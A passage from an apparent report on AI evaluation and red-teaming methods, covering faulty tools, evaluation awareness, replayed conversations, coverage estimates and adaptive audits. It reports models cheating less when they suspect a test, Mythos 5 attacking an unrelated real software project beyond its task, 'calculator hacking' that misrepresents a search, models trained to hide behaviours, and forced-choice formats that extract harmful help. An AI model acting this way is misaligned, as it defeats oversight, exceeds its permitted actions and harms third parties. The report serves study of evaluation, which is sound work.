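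*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested agents under such conditions. Its program runs an agent on a task with working tools and records every tool response. It then runs the task again with the same responses but replaces one with a faulty one. Any later tool calls that weren't in the first run go to the real tools. The researchers wrote or adapted 120 scenarios, divided equally among tools that fail openly or change their format, tools that return bad data without an error message, and tools whose output contains an attack, such as a hidden instruction to send a user's data elsewhere.

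They tested four models in five configurations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash appearing twice because they ran it in two ways. These are the numbers of scenarios that each configuration passed:

| Configuration | Failing tools (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Attacks (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first configuration | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
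| Gemini 2.5 Flash, second configuration | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

The best and worst configurations were 28 points apart. Mazumder and Lia argue that ordinary tests of task success would not show this spread, since an agent can pass them without noticing a faulty response. Every configuration had the most trouble with bad data. In one scenario, a user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, clearly labelled with its year. Three of the five configurations presented that figure as current.

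An easy fix for one fault may not help with another. When the researchers had the software retry failed calls automatically, Llama's passes in the scenarios with timeouts rose from 3 out of 10 to all 10. In the scenarios with outdated data, passes went from 4 to 3. The tool had returned an answer in those scenarios, so the software had no failed call to retry.

If an overseer tests only with working tools, δ should include the share of real tasks that involve a faulty tool. If outdated records affect 2% of tasks, for example, the overseer has to add the full 2% to the limit without further evidence. Llama failed 6 of the 10 scenarios with outdated data, so if those were typical, the failures would come to about 1.2% of tasks. But ten scenarios are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves. They suggest treating their findings on bad data as a hypothesis.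 They also introduced only one fault at a time, whereas real faults can occur together.

### Why evaluators prefer realistic questions

The limit wt + δ also depends on the assumption that a model gives a question the same response in a test as in real use. This assumption can be false when the model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how large the difference can be. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of its attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment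 used only one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. But an evaluator who had seen only the 7% would have badly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheats without that line.

Evaluation awareness can also push results the other way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a report on a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, warns that if a model thinks its surroundings are simulated, tests may overestimate how often it would misbehave in real use. Tests may instead underestimate this if the model thinks someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Evaluators therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness just by adding a margin to the failure rate.

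One response is to keep only questions that resemble real use. In 2025, Anthropic filtered unrealistic scenarios out of its automated tests. Its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, published that October, reports that the filter had a clear effect but did not solve the problem. Without the filter and some related changes, Claude Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicions of a test more than seven times as often as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1. With them, it did so more than three times as often, and 9% of the 830 transcripts still contained clear signs of suspicion.

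Anthropic also had evidence that such suspicions affect behaviour. It suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the artificial nature of a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model then voiced fewer suspicions and in some cases misbehaved more often. Even so, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

The problem persisted in 2026. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, voiced suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also found that Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words, so a filter that relies on what a model writes will miss some cases. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked awareness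 of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43% of test transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic said little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI went further and built tests out of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and an older version of ChatGPT, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a new one. They counted how often the new replies contained any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because they drew the conversations at random from recent use, w should be close to 1 for the kinds of conversation they included.

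The replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than traditional tests were. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of traditional test, 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the transcripts from real use. They mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This experiment measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it behaves differently as a result. But GPT-5.2 also reasoned, without any prompting, about being tested for alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in alignment tests and 0.018% of responses in real use.

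Replaying conversations also gave useful predictions. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's set of difficult prompts covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those kinds of misbehaviour, the prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, and the replayed conversations did so 92% of the time.

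The method did less well at predicting exact rates for GPT-5.4. Over all 20 kinds, it was no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 in 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software they used for the replays and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since addressed those differences.

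### What realistic questions leave out

Realistic testing can miss rare situations in two ways. A filter that rejects implausible scenarios removes them from the permitted set. Random sampling from real use could include them, but they may be so rare that none appears in the sample.

If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it, but a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The limit on r does not reflect the danger of such failures, because it gives a wrong opening time the same weight as help with a weapon. A rare type of question also adds almost nothing to δ, however much harm a failure on it would cause.

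Real conversations also don't include situations nobody has encountered yet. If a new model can make payments and the old one could not, conversations with the old model contain no payments, so they can't test whether the new model makes mistakes with them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about how well the method would cope with a sudden change like this.

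The replays also omitted some existing uses. Williams and colleagues replayed conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and software that connects to the models directly. If a model made serious errors when reading attached medical records, for example, these replays would not show them.

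Outside researchers have access to even less. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. OpenAI notes that people who volunteered to share their chats may have left out many of their more sensitive ones.

Faulty tools are a partial exception. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to coding agents. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so a second model imitated the tools' responses. This second model had access to the original record and could reproduce any failures in it, such as a service outage. Realistic tests can therefore include the kind of failure that AgentCheck introduces on purpose, but only as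 often as it occurred in the original work.

A realism filter is most likely to remove extreme situations. Anthropic had three sets of scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved almost perfectly in them, but it often said it suspected a test. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of this kind.

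That was a good reason not to treat the results as reassurance, but it doesn't justify stopping the tests. As Anthropic pointed out, bad results would still have been concerning. A model that attempts murder in an implausible story may only be playing along, but its developer would want to find out whether it is.

Evaluators can also try to make extreme scenarios more convincing instead of dropping them. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use one model to run a simulated scenario for another. At each step, the first model drafts several ways to continue, and a copy of the model under test suggests how to make them more realistic. The simulation then continues with the version that most resembles real use. For coding tasks, they also run the tested model inside the kind of software that coding agents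 normally use. They found that these techniques made tests more realistic and compared favourably with using the same computing power for more attempts. But an event such as an attempted murder is so unusual that a model may suspect a test however convincing the details are.

Real users sometimes face unusual situations too. Anthropic expects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 will rarely refuse real users' requests because it suspects a test. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, the company adds that when a real case seems outlandish, it is safer for the model to express doubt than to go along with something potentially harmful. This makes sense when someone asks the model to do harm. But a nurse treating a bizarre but real poisoning needs an answer, and a model that thinks she is part of a test may not give her a useful one. Evaluators who use only plausible scenarios will not find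 out how the model responds in cases like hers.

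## Coverage in red teaming

A failure rate tells an overseer how often a system fails, but not in how many different ways. A red team looks for the different ways, and needs some idea of how many it has missed. Coverage is the share of relevant situations or failure types that testing has reached. If R is the list of relevant items and T is the list of items that testing reached, then

coverage = |T ∩ R| / |R|,

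where T ∩ R means the items on both lists and the bars mean "the number of".

Coverage depends heavily on the choice of R. Suppose a red team asks the pharmacy's chatbot about each of 40 common medicines, and every question concerns an adult under 65. Coverage is 100% if the team counts medicines, but 33% if it counts three age groups (children, adults under 65 and older adults).

Failure types are harder to list than medicines, because nobody knows in advance how many ways a system can fail.

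### Categories of failure

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for failures in AI agents and sorts them by cause. The program builds new tests from benchmark tasks that an agent has failed. When the agent fails one of these tests, a language model explains what went wrong. To find out whether the error recurs, the program can then build "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected cause but change details such as the subject or the file format. Finally, it groups failures with similar causes and describes each group.

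The researchers ran the program on 22 combinations of a model and the software that operates it, and collected 1,244 failures. For comparison, they also sorted 961 failures into eight fixed categories. One category, "incomplete", held 264 failures, which the program had split into 163 groups. For example, some agents planned an action and never took it, while others did the work but stopped before delivering the file. A red team that marked "incomplete" as covered after its first such failure would have found only one of the 163 groups.

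The finer count isn't the true number of failure types either. The program requires the failures in a group to resemble one another more than they resemble any failure outside it. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group contained 650 failures. A stricter version produced 665 groups, only 38 of which contained more than one failure.

Some ways of grouping are still better than others. When the program assigned new failures to its groups, a language model that compared the failures directly agreed with 91.8% of the assignments made with the requirement and 78.0% of those made without it. Two people checked a sample of 30 failures and accepted an average of 90% of the descriptions. But these checks show only that the groups make sense, and a different sensible grouping could give a different total.

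Some of the groups may also be specific to one task. The researchers tested 119 of the program's explanations on sibling tasks, and in 48 cases the error never recurred. Covering many subjects does not guarantee finding a wide range of failures. The starting tasks included law, medicine, spreadsheets and customer service, but in one set of 16 combinations, five tasks accounted for about 94% of the groups.

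### Activity inside the model

Software engineers often measure coverage by counting how many lines of a program their tests run. This doesn't work for a neural network, since nearly all of its code runs on every input. Some researchers instead count neurons, the small units that make up the network. In the simplest version, a test set covers a neuron if at least one input pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold.

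In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) examined whether such coverage measures help testers find errors in language models. Coverage depended heavily on the threshold. The same kind of test set covered 97% of the neurons in LLaMA-2 at the lowest threshold, 60% at the middle one and 37% at the highest.

Tests could also reach complete coverage without finding any errors. The researchers began with 5,000 inputs that each model had classified correctly. For BERT, a model from 2018, these inputs covered practically 100% of the neurons at the lowest threshold. The researchers then made small changes to the inputs' wording and produced thousands of errors, but these could barely raise the coverage score because it was already near its maximum.

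Other versions of the measure left more room for improvement, but they barely distinguished errors from harmless changes. Changing "How" to "Htow" in one question left the model's answer intact, while changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the answer wrong. Adding inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than adding altered inputs that the model still got right. Nearly all of the increase came from new inputs, whether or not they caused errors.

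Neuron coverage was better at measuring variety, ranking varied test sets above repetitive ones in 44 of 56 comparisons. It also helped a little in guiding the search for errors. A program that altered inputs at random caused errors in 15.89% of 10,000 attempts. The error rate rose to 20.45% when the program kept building on inputs that increased any of three coverage measures, but only to 16.04% when it used the least useful measure alone.

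These results support using neuron coverage to help choose tests, but not treating it as evidence that testing is complete. The models date from 2018 to 2023 and are tiny by current standards, so the figures may differ for newer models. An overseer with only black-box access could not calculate neuron coverage.

### Success rates

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in making a system misbehave. People compare these rates to decide which system is safer or which attack method is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound.

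One problem is that the rate usually counts goals rather than attempts. A team has a list of harmful requests and counts how many of them the system eventually fulfils, however many attempts this takes. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain request 1% of the time. A team that tries once will probably record a refusal. If it tries 392 times and counts any harmful reply as a success, its chance of success is

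1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues chose this number because an earlier study had compared one method's best result from 392 replies with another method's single reply. The study reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the number of attempts alone could produce a gap that large. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. The best specialised method in another study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

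Any statement of coverage should include the number of attempts per question. An evaluator who is allowed to ask each question only once can cover every question on the list and still miss most of the faults that a persistent user would find.

Errors by the judge, usually another language model, can also distort a comparison. If a share α of replies is truly harmful, the expected success rate is

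α × (share of harmful replies flagged) + (1 − α) × (share of harmless replies flagged).

Suppose half of the replies from each of two systems are harmful. For the first system, the judge flags 76% of the harmful replies and 16% of the harmless ones, so the reported rate of harmful replies is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks considerably worse, even though the two are equally unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time about both.

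Test questions may not belong in the category they are supposed to cover. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" requests, ten for each of 16 categories. Some were harmless, such as a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that complying with one of the ten requests in the political activities category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so an overseer who counted ten tests in that category might have only one.

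Huang and colleagues had similar trouble with their automatically built tests. In 565 of 1,451 rounds of construction, a reviewing model found a shortcut that would let an agent pass the test without doing the intended work.

A red team doesn't always need to estimate how often a system fails. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof", because one genuine example shows that a system can fail in a particular way. Restricting the questions doesn't weaken such an example, only the conclusion people draw when the team finds nothing.

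### Estimating what is still missing

A red team can't calculate its coverage of failure types directly, because it doesn't know how many it hasn't found. But it can estimate the chance that its next test question will reveal a new one. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), this method comes from a 1953 paper in which Good reported on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

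Let n be the number of probes and φ₁ the number of failure types that the team has seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next probe reveals a new type ≈ φ₁ / n.

Suppose a team has made 2,000 probes and seen 20 failure types exactly once. If a randomly chosen probe had come last, it would have revealed a new type only if no other probe had revealed the same one, which is true of 20 of the 2,000 probes. The estimated chance that the next probe reveals a new type is therefore 20/2,000, or 1%. If the team makes another 500 probes of the same kind, it should expect to find up to about five new types.

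The algebra is short. Let pᵢ be the chance that a probe reveals type i. After n probes, the expected chance that the next one reveals a new type is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ,

because the team must have missed type i every time so far and then find it. The expected value of φ₁/n is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is almost the same when n is large.

Suppose 500 of the 2,000 probes were long conversations, these produced 17 of the 20 types seen once, and no type appeared in both long and short conversations. A new rule then restricts the team to short conversations.

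| Probes | Number | Types seen once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| Long conversations | 500 | 17 | 3.4% |
| Short conversations | 1,500 | 3 | 0.2% |

Under the rule, the team's estimate falls from 1% to 0.2%. The system has not changed, and the campaign looks much more complete only because the team has stopped testing the areas where new failures appear.

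The 0.2% figure is a reasonable estimate for short conversations, and it is the one the overseer needs if the product also prevents users from having long ones. If users can still have long conversations, and these resemble the team's, about one in 29 will reveal a type of failure the team has never seen.

A system with a low estimate may still fail often. For example, a chatbot could give the same wrong opening time in a third of its replies and have no other faults left to find. The failure-rate limits discussed earlier concern how often a system fails, but neither they nor the estimate reflects how severe the failures are.

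The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be a new kind also depends on how the team groups failures. If the team uses eight broad categories and has seen each at least twice, the estimate is zero. If it groups failures as finely as in Huang and colleagues' set of 665 groups, most failures are the only one in their group, and the estimate would be more than half. A team that reports the estimate should therefore say how it grouped the failures, and ideally also give estimates for a coarser and a finer grouping.

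Small numbers are another source of error. With only three types seen once, one more or one fewer would change the estimate by a third. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) uses the estimate to decide when to stop rerunning a program that sorts data into clusters, but warns that relying on the estimate alone could end the reruns too early. A red team that stops when φ₁ reaches zero also risks stopping too early.

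The usual guarantees also assume that the probes are independent draws from a single distribution, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains. Red teams often break this assumption, and *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which the estimate then fails badly. Results come in runs, with the same result appearing two or three times in a row, and there are so many possible results that each run nearly always brings a new one. Hardly any result appears exactly once, so the estimate stays close to zero however long the record becomes. But a run lasts 2.5 probes on average, so the true chance that the next probe gives a new result is about 40%.

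Red teamers can produce a similar record just by repeating each probe that caused a failure, to confirm the result. They can avoid this by counting a probe and its repeats as one probe. It is harder to correct for probes that the team chose because of earlier answers.

### The form of the question

Red teams often plan their coverage by subject, setting a number of questions for each, such as fraud or violence. This doesn't account for the form of the question, which can matter more than the subject.

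Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, wrote 300 harmful questions on five subjects, in Chinese and English. They gave the questions to 14 models in seven forms, from an open question to several kinds of multiple choice with no option to refuse. In English, the average share of replies that gave concrete harmful help rose from 5.0% for open questions to 51.7% when the models had to choose, and in Chinese from 4.7% to 53.4%. The rates then fell somewhat in the most demanding forms.

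The effect varied greatly between models. By a looser definition of failure, GPT-4o failed on 1% of the open questions in Chinese and 31% of those that required a choice, while GPT-5's failure rate rose from almost zero to 1.7%. Adding an option to refuse nearly eliminated failures for some models. In English, it cut GPT-4o's failure rate from 34.3% to 1.3%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 70.0% to 64.7%.

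The seven forms differed in several ways at once, and the researchers don't claim to have isolated a single cause. They also tested only single messages. Still, the results show that an overseer who is allowed to ask only open questions could badly underestimate the risk of a product that makes a model choose from a menu.

One way to include form is to combine it with subject. Five subjects and seven forms make 35 cells. Open questions on all five subjects cover every subject but only 5 of the 35 cells, or 14%. Huang and colleagues' program uses a grid of this sort to decide where to look next. If n(c) is the number of tests so far in cell c, it picks

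c* = arg min n(c),

the cell with the fewest tests, and breaks ties at random. The grid grows quickly, however. With four lengths of conversation and three kinds of setting, the 35 cells become 420, and a team with a small budget will leave most of them empty.

A restriction can make coverage look higher than it is. Suppose a team has tested 21 of the 35 cells in the grid, or 60%. A rule then bans two of the seven forms, which puts ten untested cells off-limits. If the team deletes those cells from the grid, its coverage rises to 21 out of 25, or 84%, without any new tests. Deleting them makes sense if users can't ask questions in those forms either. Otherwise the team should keep them in the total and report them as untested.

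### Asking about an act and setting the task

Asking a model about an action can produce a very different result from giving it a task in which it could take that action. In a July 2026 cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project that had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation to find out why.

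The researchers stopped the record shortly before the harmful act and edited the model's summary of its work. They made up to 16 edits, adding evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. From that point, they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of its task. When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside its task after about four edits on average. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every observed run, even after all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

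An overseer who could only ask questions about the scenario would have received the right answers and might have concluded that the model would behave well. The fault appeared only when the model had to carry out the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they had said an attack would harm real people.

The wording of the direct question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and actions in three models rather than six. A report that a model "knows" an act is harmful should therefore include the exact question the overseer asked.

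A red team may also need to vary how easily the model can do harm. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while GPT-5.5 never did. But the reasons for stopping in GPT-5.5's written reasoning were mostly practical obstacles, rather than the harm or the limits of the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models which stop for such reasons might attack more often when it is easier. A red team that used only difficult scenarios could therefore see no attacks from a model that was stopped only by practical obstacles.

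In the simulations, some newer Anthropic models attacked rarely or never, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was due to that suspicion. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results.

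## Adaptive questioning and the loss of follow-ups

Adaptive questioning means choosing each question based on earlier answers. A tester who gets a strange answer about ibuprofen, for example, will usually want to check whether the chatbot makes the same mistake with other painkillers. Overseers who must submit all their questions in advance can't follow up like this, so they may miss faults even when they are allowed more than enough questions to find them.

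An overseer can also use earlier answers to decide when to stop. This requires less freedom than choosing follow-up questions, because an overseer with a fixed list can still stop early if the answers arrive one at a time.

### Choosing when to stop

In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) studied when to stop asking questions, separately from which questions to ask. They trained small neural networks to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then tested whether the rate of positive predictions differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points. The auditor submitted up to 4,000 people's records, one at a time and in random order.

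After each answer, the auditor calculates

Λ = ln(best fit with a violation / best fit without one),

where "best fit" is how probable the answers so far would be under the most favourable assumption of that kind. The auditor reports a violation if Λ reaches 2.77, when a violation fits 16 times as well as compliance. It reports compliance if Λ falls to −1.56, when compliance fits almost five times as well. If the records run out first, the result is inconclusive.

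The table shows 20 audits of each of three models that broke the 5-point limit. In the last row, the gap covers only people who actually earn more than $50,000.

| True gap | Average number of queries | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2 points | 191 | 20 of 20 |
| 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 of 20 |
| 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 of 20 |

Stopping early saved a lot of work when the violation was large. Closer to the limit, it saved less and often gave no verdict, though none of the verdicts on these three models were wrong. A test that always used the full sample was right every time, but the last row makes it look more reliable than it is, because the full sample there was the entire pool of 3,362 records, which the researchers had also used to work out the correct answer.

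Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that their stopping thresholds guarantee a particular error rate, and the auditor wrongly reported a violation in 2 of 20 audits of another model. Overseers should at least set the stopping rule before they start, because someone who checks after every answer and stops as soon as the result looks good will too often get a favourable result by luck.

### One change among 1,024 points

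Choosing each question based on earlier answers can save far more. Suppose an overseer wants to find which of 1,024 income levels is the lowest at which a bank's model approves a loan, with the rest of the application unchanged. Each test application shows whether that threshold is at or below the income tested.

An overseer who can adapt starts by asking about level 512. If the model approves, the change comes in levels 1 to 512; otherwise, it comes in levels 513 to 1,024. Each further question halves the range again. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the overseer can find the exact level with ten questions.

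An overseer with a fixed list needs 1,023 questions, one for each pair of neighbouring levels. For example, the list must include level 300 to tell a change at level 300 from one at level 301, because the model's decisions at all other levels are the same in both cases.

A few opportunities to follow up recover most of the loss:

| Rounds of questions | Questions per round | Total |
|---|---|---|
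| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

With two rounds, for example, the overseer's first 31 questions divide the levels into 32 groups of 32. Another 31 questions find the right level within one group.

Follow-ups would be unnecessary if the overseer could ask whether the change lies in any chosen set of levels. If the levels are numbered from 0 to 1,023, each number can be written with ten binary digits. The overseer can then identify the right level by asking whether the first digit of its number is a 1, whether the second is, and so on. None of these ten questions depends on an earlier answer, so the overseer can choose them all in advance.

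A real loan application contains only one income, so the overseer can't ask about sets like these. Follow-ups therefore matter most when the form of the question is already restricted. Ten questions are enough if the rules only ban follow-ups or only narrow the form, but the overseer needs 1,023 if they do both.

### Why follow-ups do not find a single hidden trigger

Suppose the bank's model wrongly rejects every applicant at one income level and treats everyone else properly. As with the six-digit code, every answer is normal until the overseer asks about that income level, so the overseer could have written the same questions in the same order beforehand.

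Many faults affect a group of related questions, so one failure suggests where to look for more. In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten language models wrote questions for one another over 3,600 rounds. Each questioner had access to its opponent's earlier results. After a failure, the next question stayed in the same subject area 20.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer.

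The weaknesses also tended to last. Models that had failed in a subject in the first half of the games failed on 31.4% of the same questioner's new questions about that subject in the second half, compared with 7.1% for models that had not failed in it before. When the new questions came from a different questioner, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%. Part of the gap may reflect differences in the models' overall accuracy, which ranged from 65% to 99%.

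### Adaptive and fixed questions compared

The most direct comparison comes from a Microsoft paper, *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), which compared ways of finding unfaithful or incomplete answers from an assistant that answers questions about meetings. Every method could ask 200 questions about each of five transcripts. The main adaptive method asked ten questions per round, and after each round a language model reviewed which kinds of question had exposed faults and chose what to try next.

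| How the method chose its questions | Share that exposed a fault |
|---|---|
| Adaptively, in 20 rounds of ten | 7.1% |
| Adaptively, one at a time | 6.5% |
| All 200 written at once | 4.5% |
| Kinds of question picked at random | 2.9% |

This is about 14 faults per transcript for the main adaptive method and nine for the fixed list. The adaptive method did no better than random picking in the first round, but by the fifteenth it had found about 3.5 times as many faults. Asking questions one at a time had no clear benefit over asking them in rounds of ten, and took more than four times as long. As in the loan example, overseers may lose little by having to wait for a batch of answers, provided they can then send another.

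These figures depend on the language model that judged the answers. In a separate check, 85% of the answers it flagged were faulty, and it flagged 81% of all the faulty answers.

Fixed questions can also go out of date. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested whether models abandon a correct answer when a user insists it is wrong. Fixed tests published in February 2024 made four newer models give in at most 1.4% of the time. The researchers trained a small model to write the user's messages, rewarding it when the tested model gave in. Its messages worked between 18% and 52% of the time. An overseer with only the fixed tests would have thought the newer models had almost overcome the problem.

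The comparison was unequal, because the training took up to a few thousand queries. Fixed tests also did better in three of the five models on another task, which checked whether a model forgets a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as a dietary restriction. They exposed failures 35% to 40% of the time in those models, against 15% to 25% for the adaptive method. In the two largest models, fixed tests exposed failures 5% of the time and the adaptive method 11% to 16%. This task had only 20 fixed tests, so 5% means that one test exposed a failure.

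The number of turns can also affect the conclusion. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes audits in which GPT-5.5 questioned versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained on differently filtered data. One filtering method seemed to reduce concerning behaviour in audits of up to 30 turns, but not in audits of up to 10. An overseer limited to 10 turns would have seen no reason to use that method.

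The value of follow-up questions depends on how well the person or program chooses them. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 26 people answered both adaptive and fixed follow-up questions, and a language model used the transcripts to predict their answers to other questions. It was right 40.2% of the time with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference too small to be reliable. The study involved people rather than AI systems, but an auditor can also choose follow-ups that reveal no more than fixed questions would.

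Automated auditors that question a model freely can sometimes identify its hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid confessing it. An agent powered by Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model freely, then made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

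The agent's success rate rose to as much as 58.0% when it could have another model write a varied batch of prompts and return all the responses. With the same prompting techniques but no batches, the rate stayed at about 35%. The agent evidently needed more variety than it produced by following its own leads. But most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest models to audit, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

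### An audit by queries alone

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (November 2026), Liu and Yang tested an AI auditor that could choose all its own queries but could not see inside the models it audited. They used data from a large international trial of stroke treatments to train eight models that predicted how patients would fare over the next six months.

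They then made three copies of each model and planted a different kind of flaw in each. One copy underestimated risk for a group of patients who shared certain characteristics. Another reversed the effect of an established risk factor. The third predicted a sudden, medically implausible jump in risk, for example at a particular age.

GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited the eight clean models and 24 flawed copies three times each, without knowing which were flawed. It wrote code that submitted invented patients to a model and analysed the predictions. A typical audit took 12 runs of code, each of which could cover many patients. GPT-6 Astra could see the results of one run before planning the next.

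Sixty-nine of the 72 audits (96%) found the planted flaw. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. The one flaw they missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of these reports with a program, and 655 (60%) failed. They had expected no more than 10% to fail.

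Most of the failed reports described something real. In 412 cases, the problem was present but smaller than the check required. Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of patients but not on average. The other 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described problems that the researchers could not find in the model.

The order of the reports helped with flawed models, since GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models. The top problem passed the check in only 6 of those audits, and in 11 the researchers could not find it in the model. An overseer who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore has to check even the top problem.

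Seeing inside the models might not have helped much. GPT-6 Astra also wrote formulas that imitated the models' predictions with an average accuracy (R²) of 0.976, where 1 is perfect. For two neural networks, access to the weights raised R² only from 0.947 to 0.951. But an accurate description of a model was not a reliable source of medical knowledge. Of 601 unexpected relationships GPT-6 Astra found in the clean models, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen relationships.

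### How far prior knowledge can replace follow-ups

Liu and Yang also wrote a script to look for the flaws. It found all 24, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote the script, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of those factors. The script also measured problems in much the same way as the check, so its reports were almost bound to pass.

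The script's success suggests that an overseer who knows what kinds of fault to expect can plan most of an audit beforehand. But the study doesn't show how much GPT-6 Astra gained from follow-ups, because Liu and Yang never limited it to a fixed list of queries. Their script wasn't a simple fixed list either, since it built up its descriptions of patient groups step by step. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the same three kinds of problem, so the study doesn't show how well it or the script would handle an unexpected kind.

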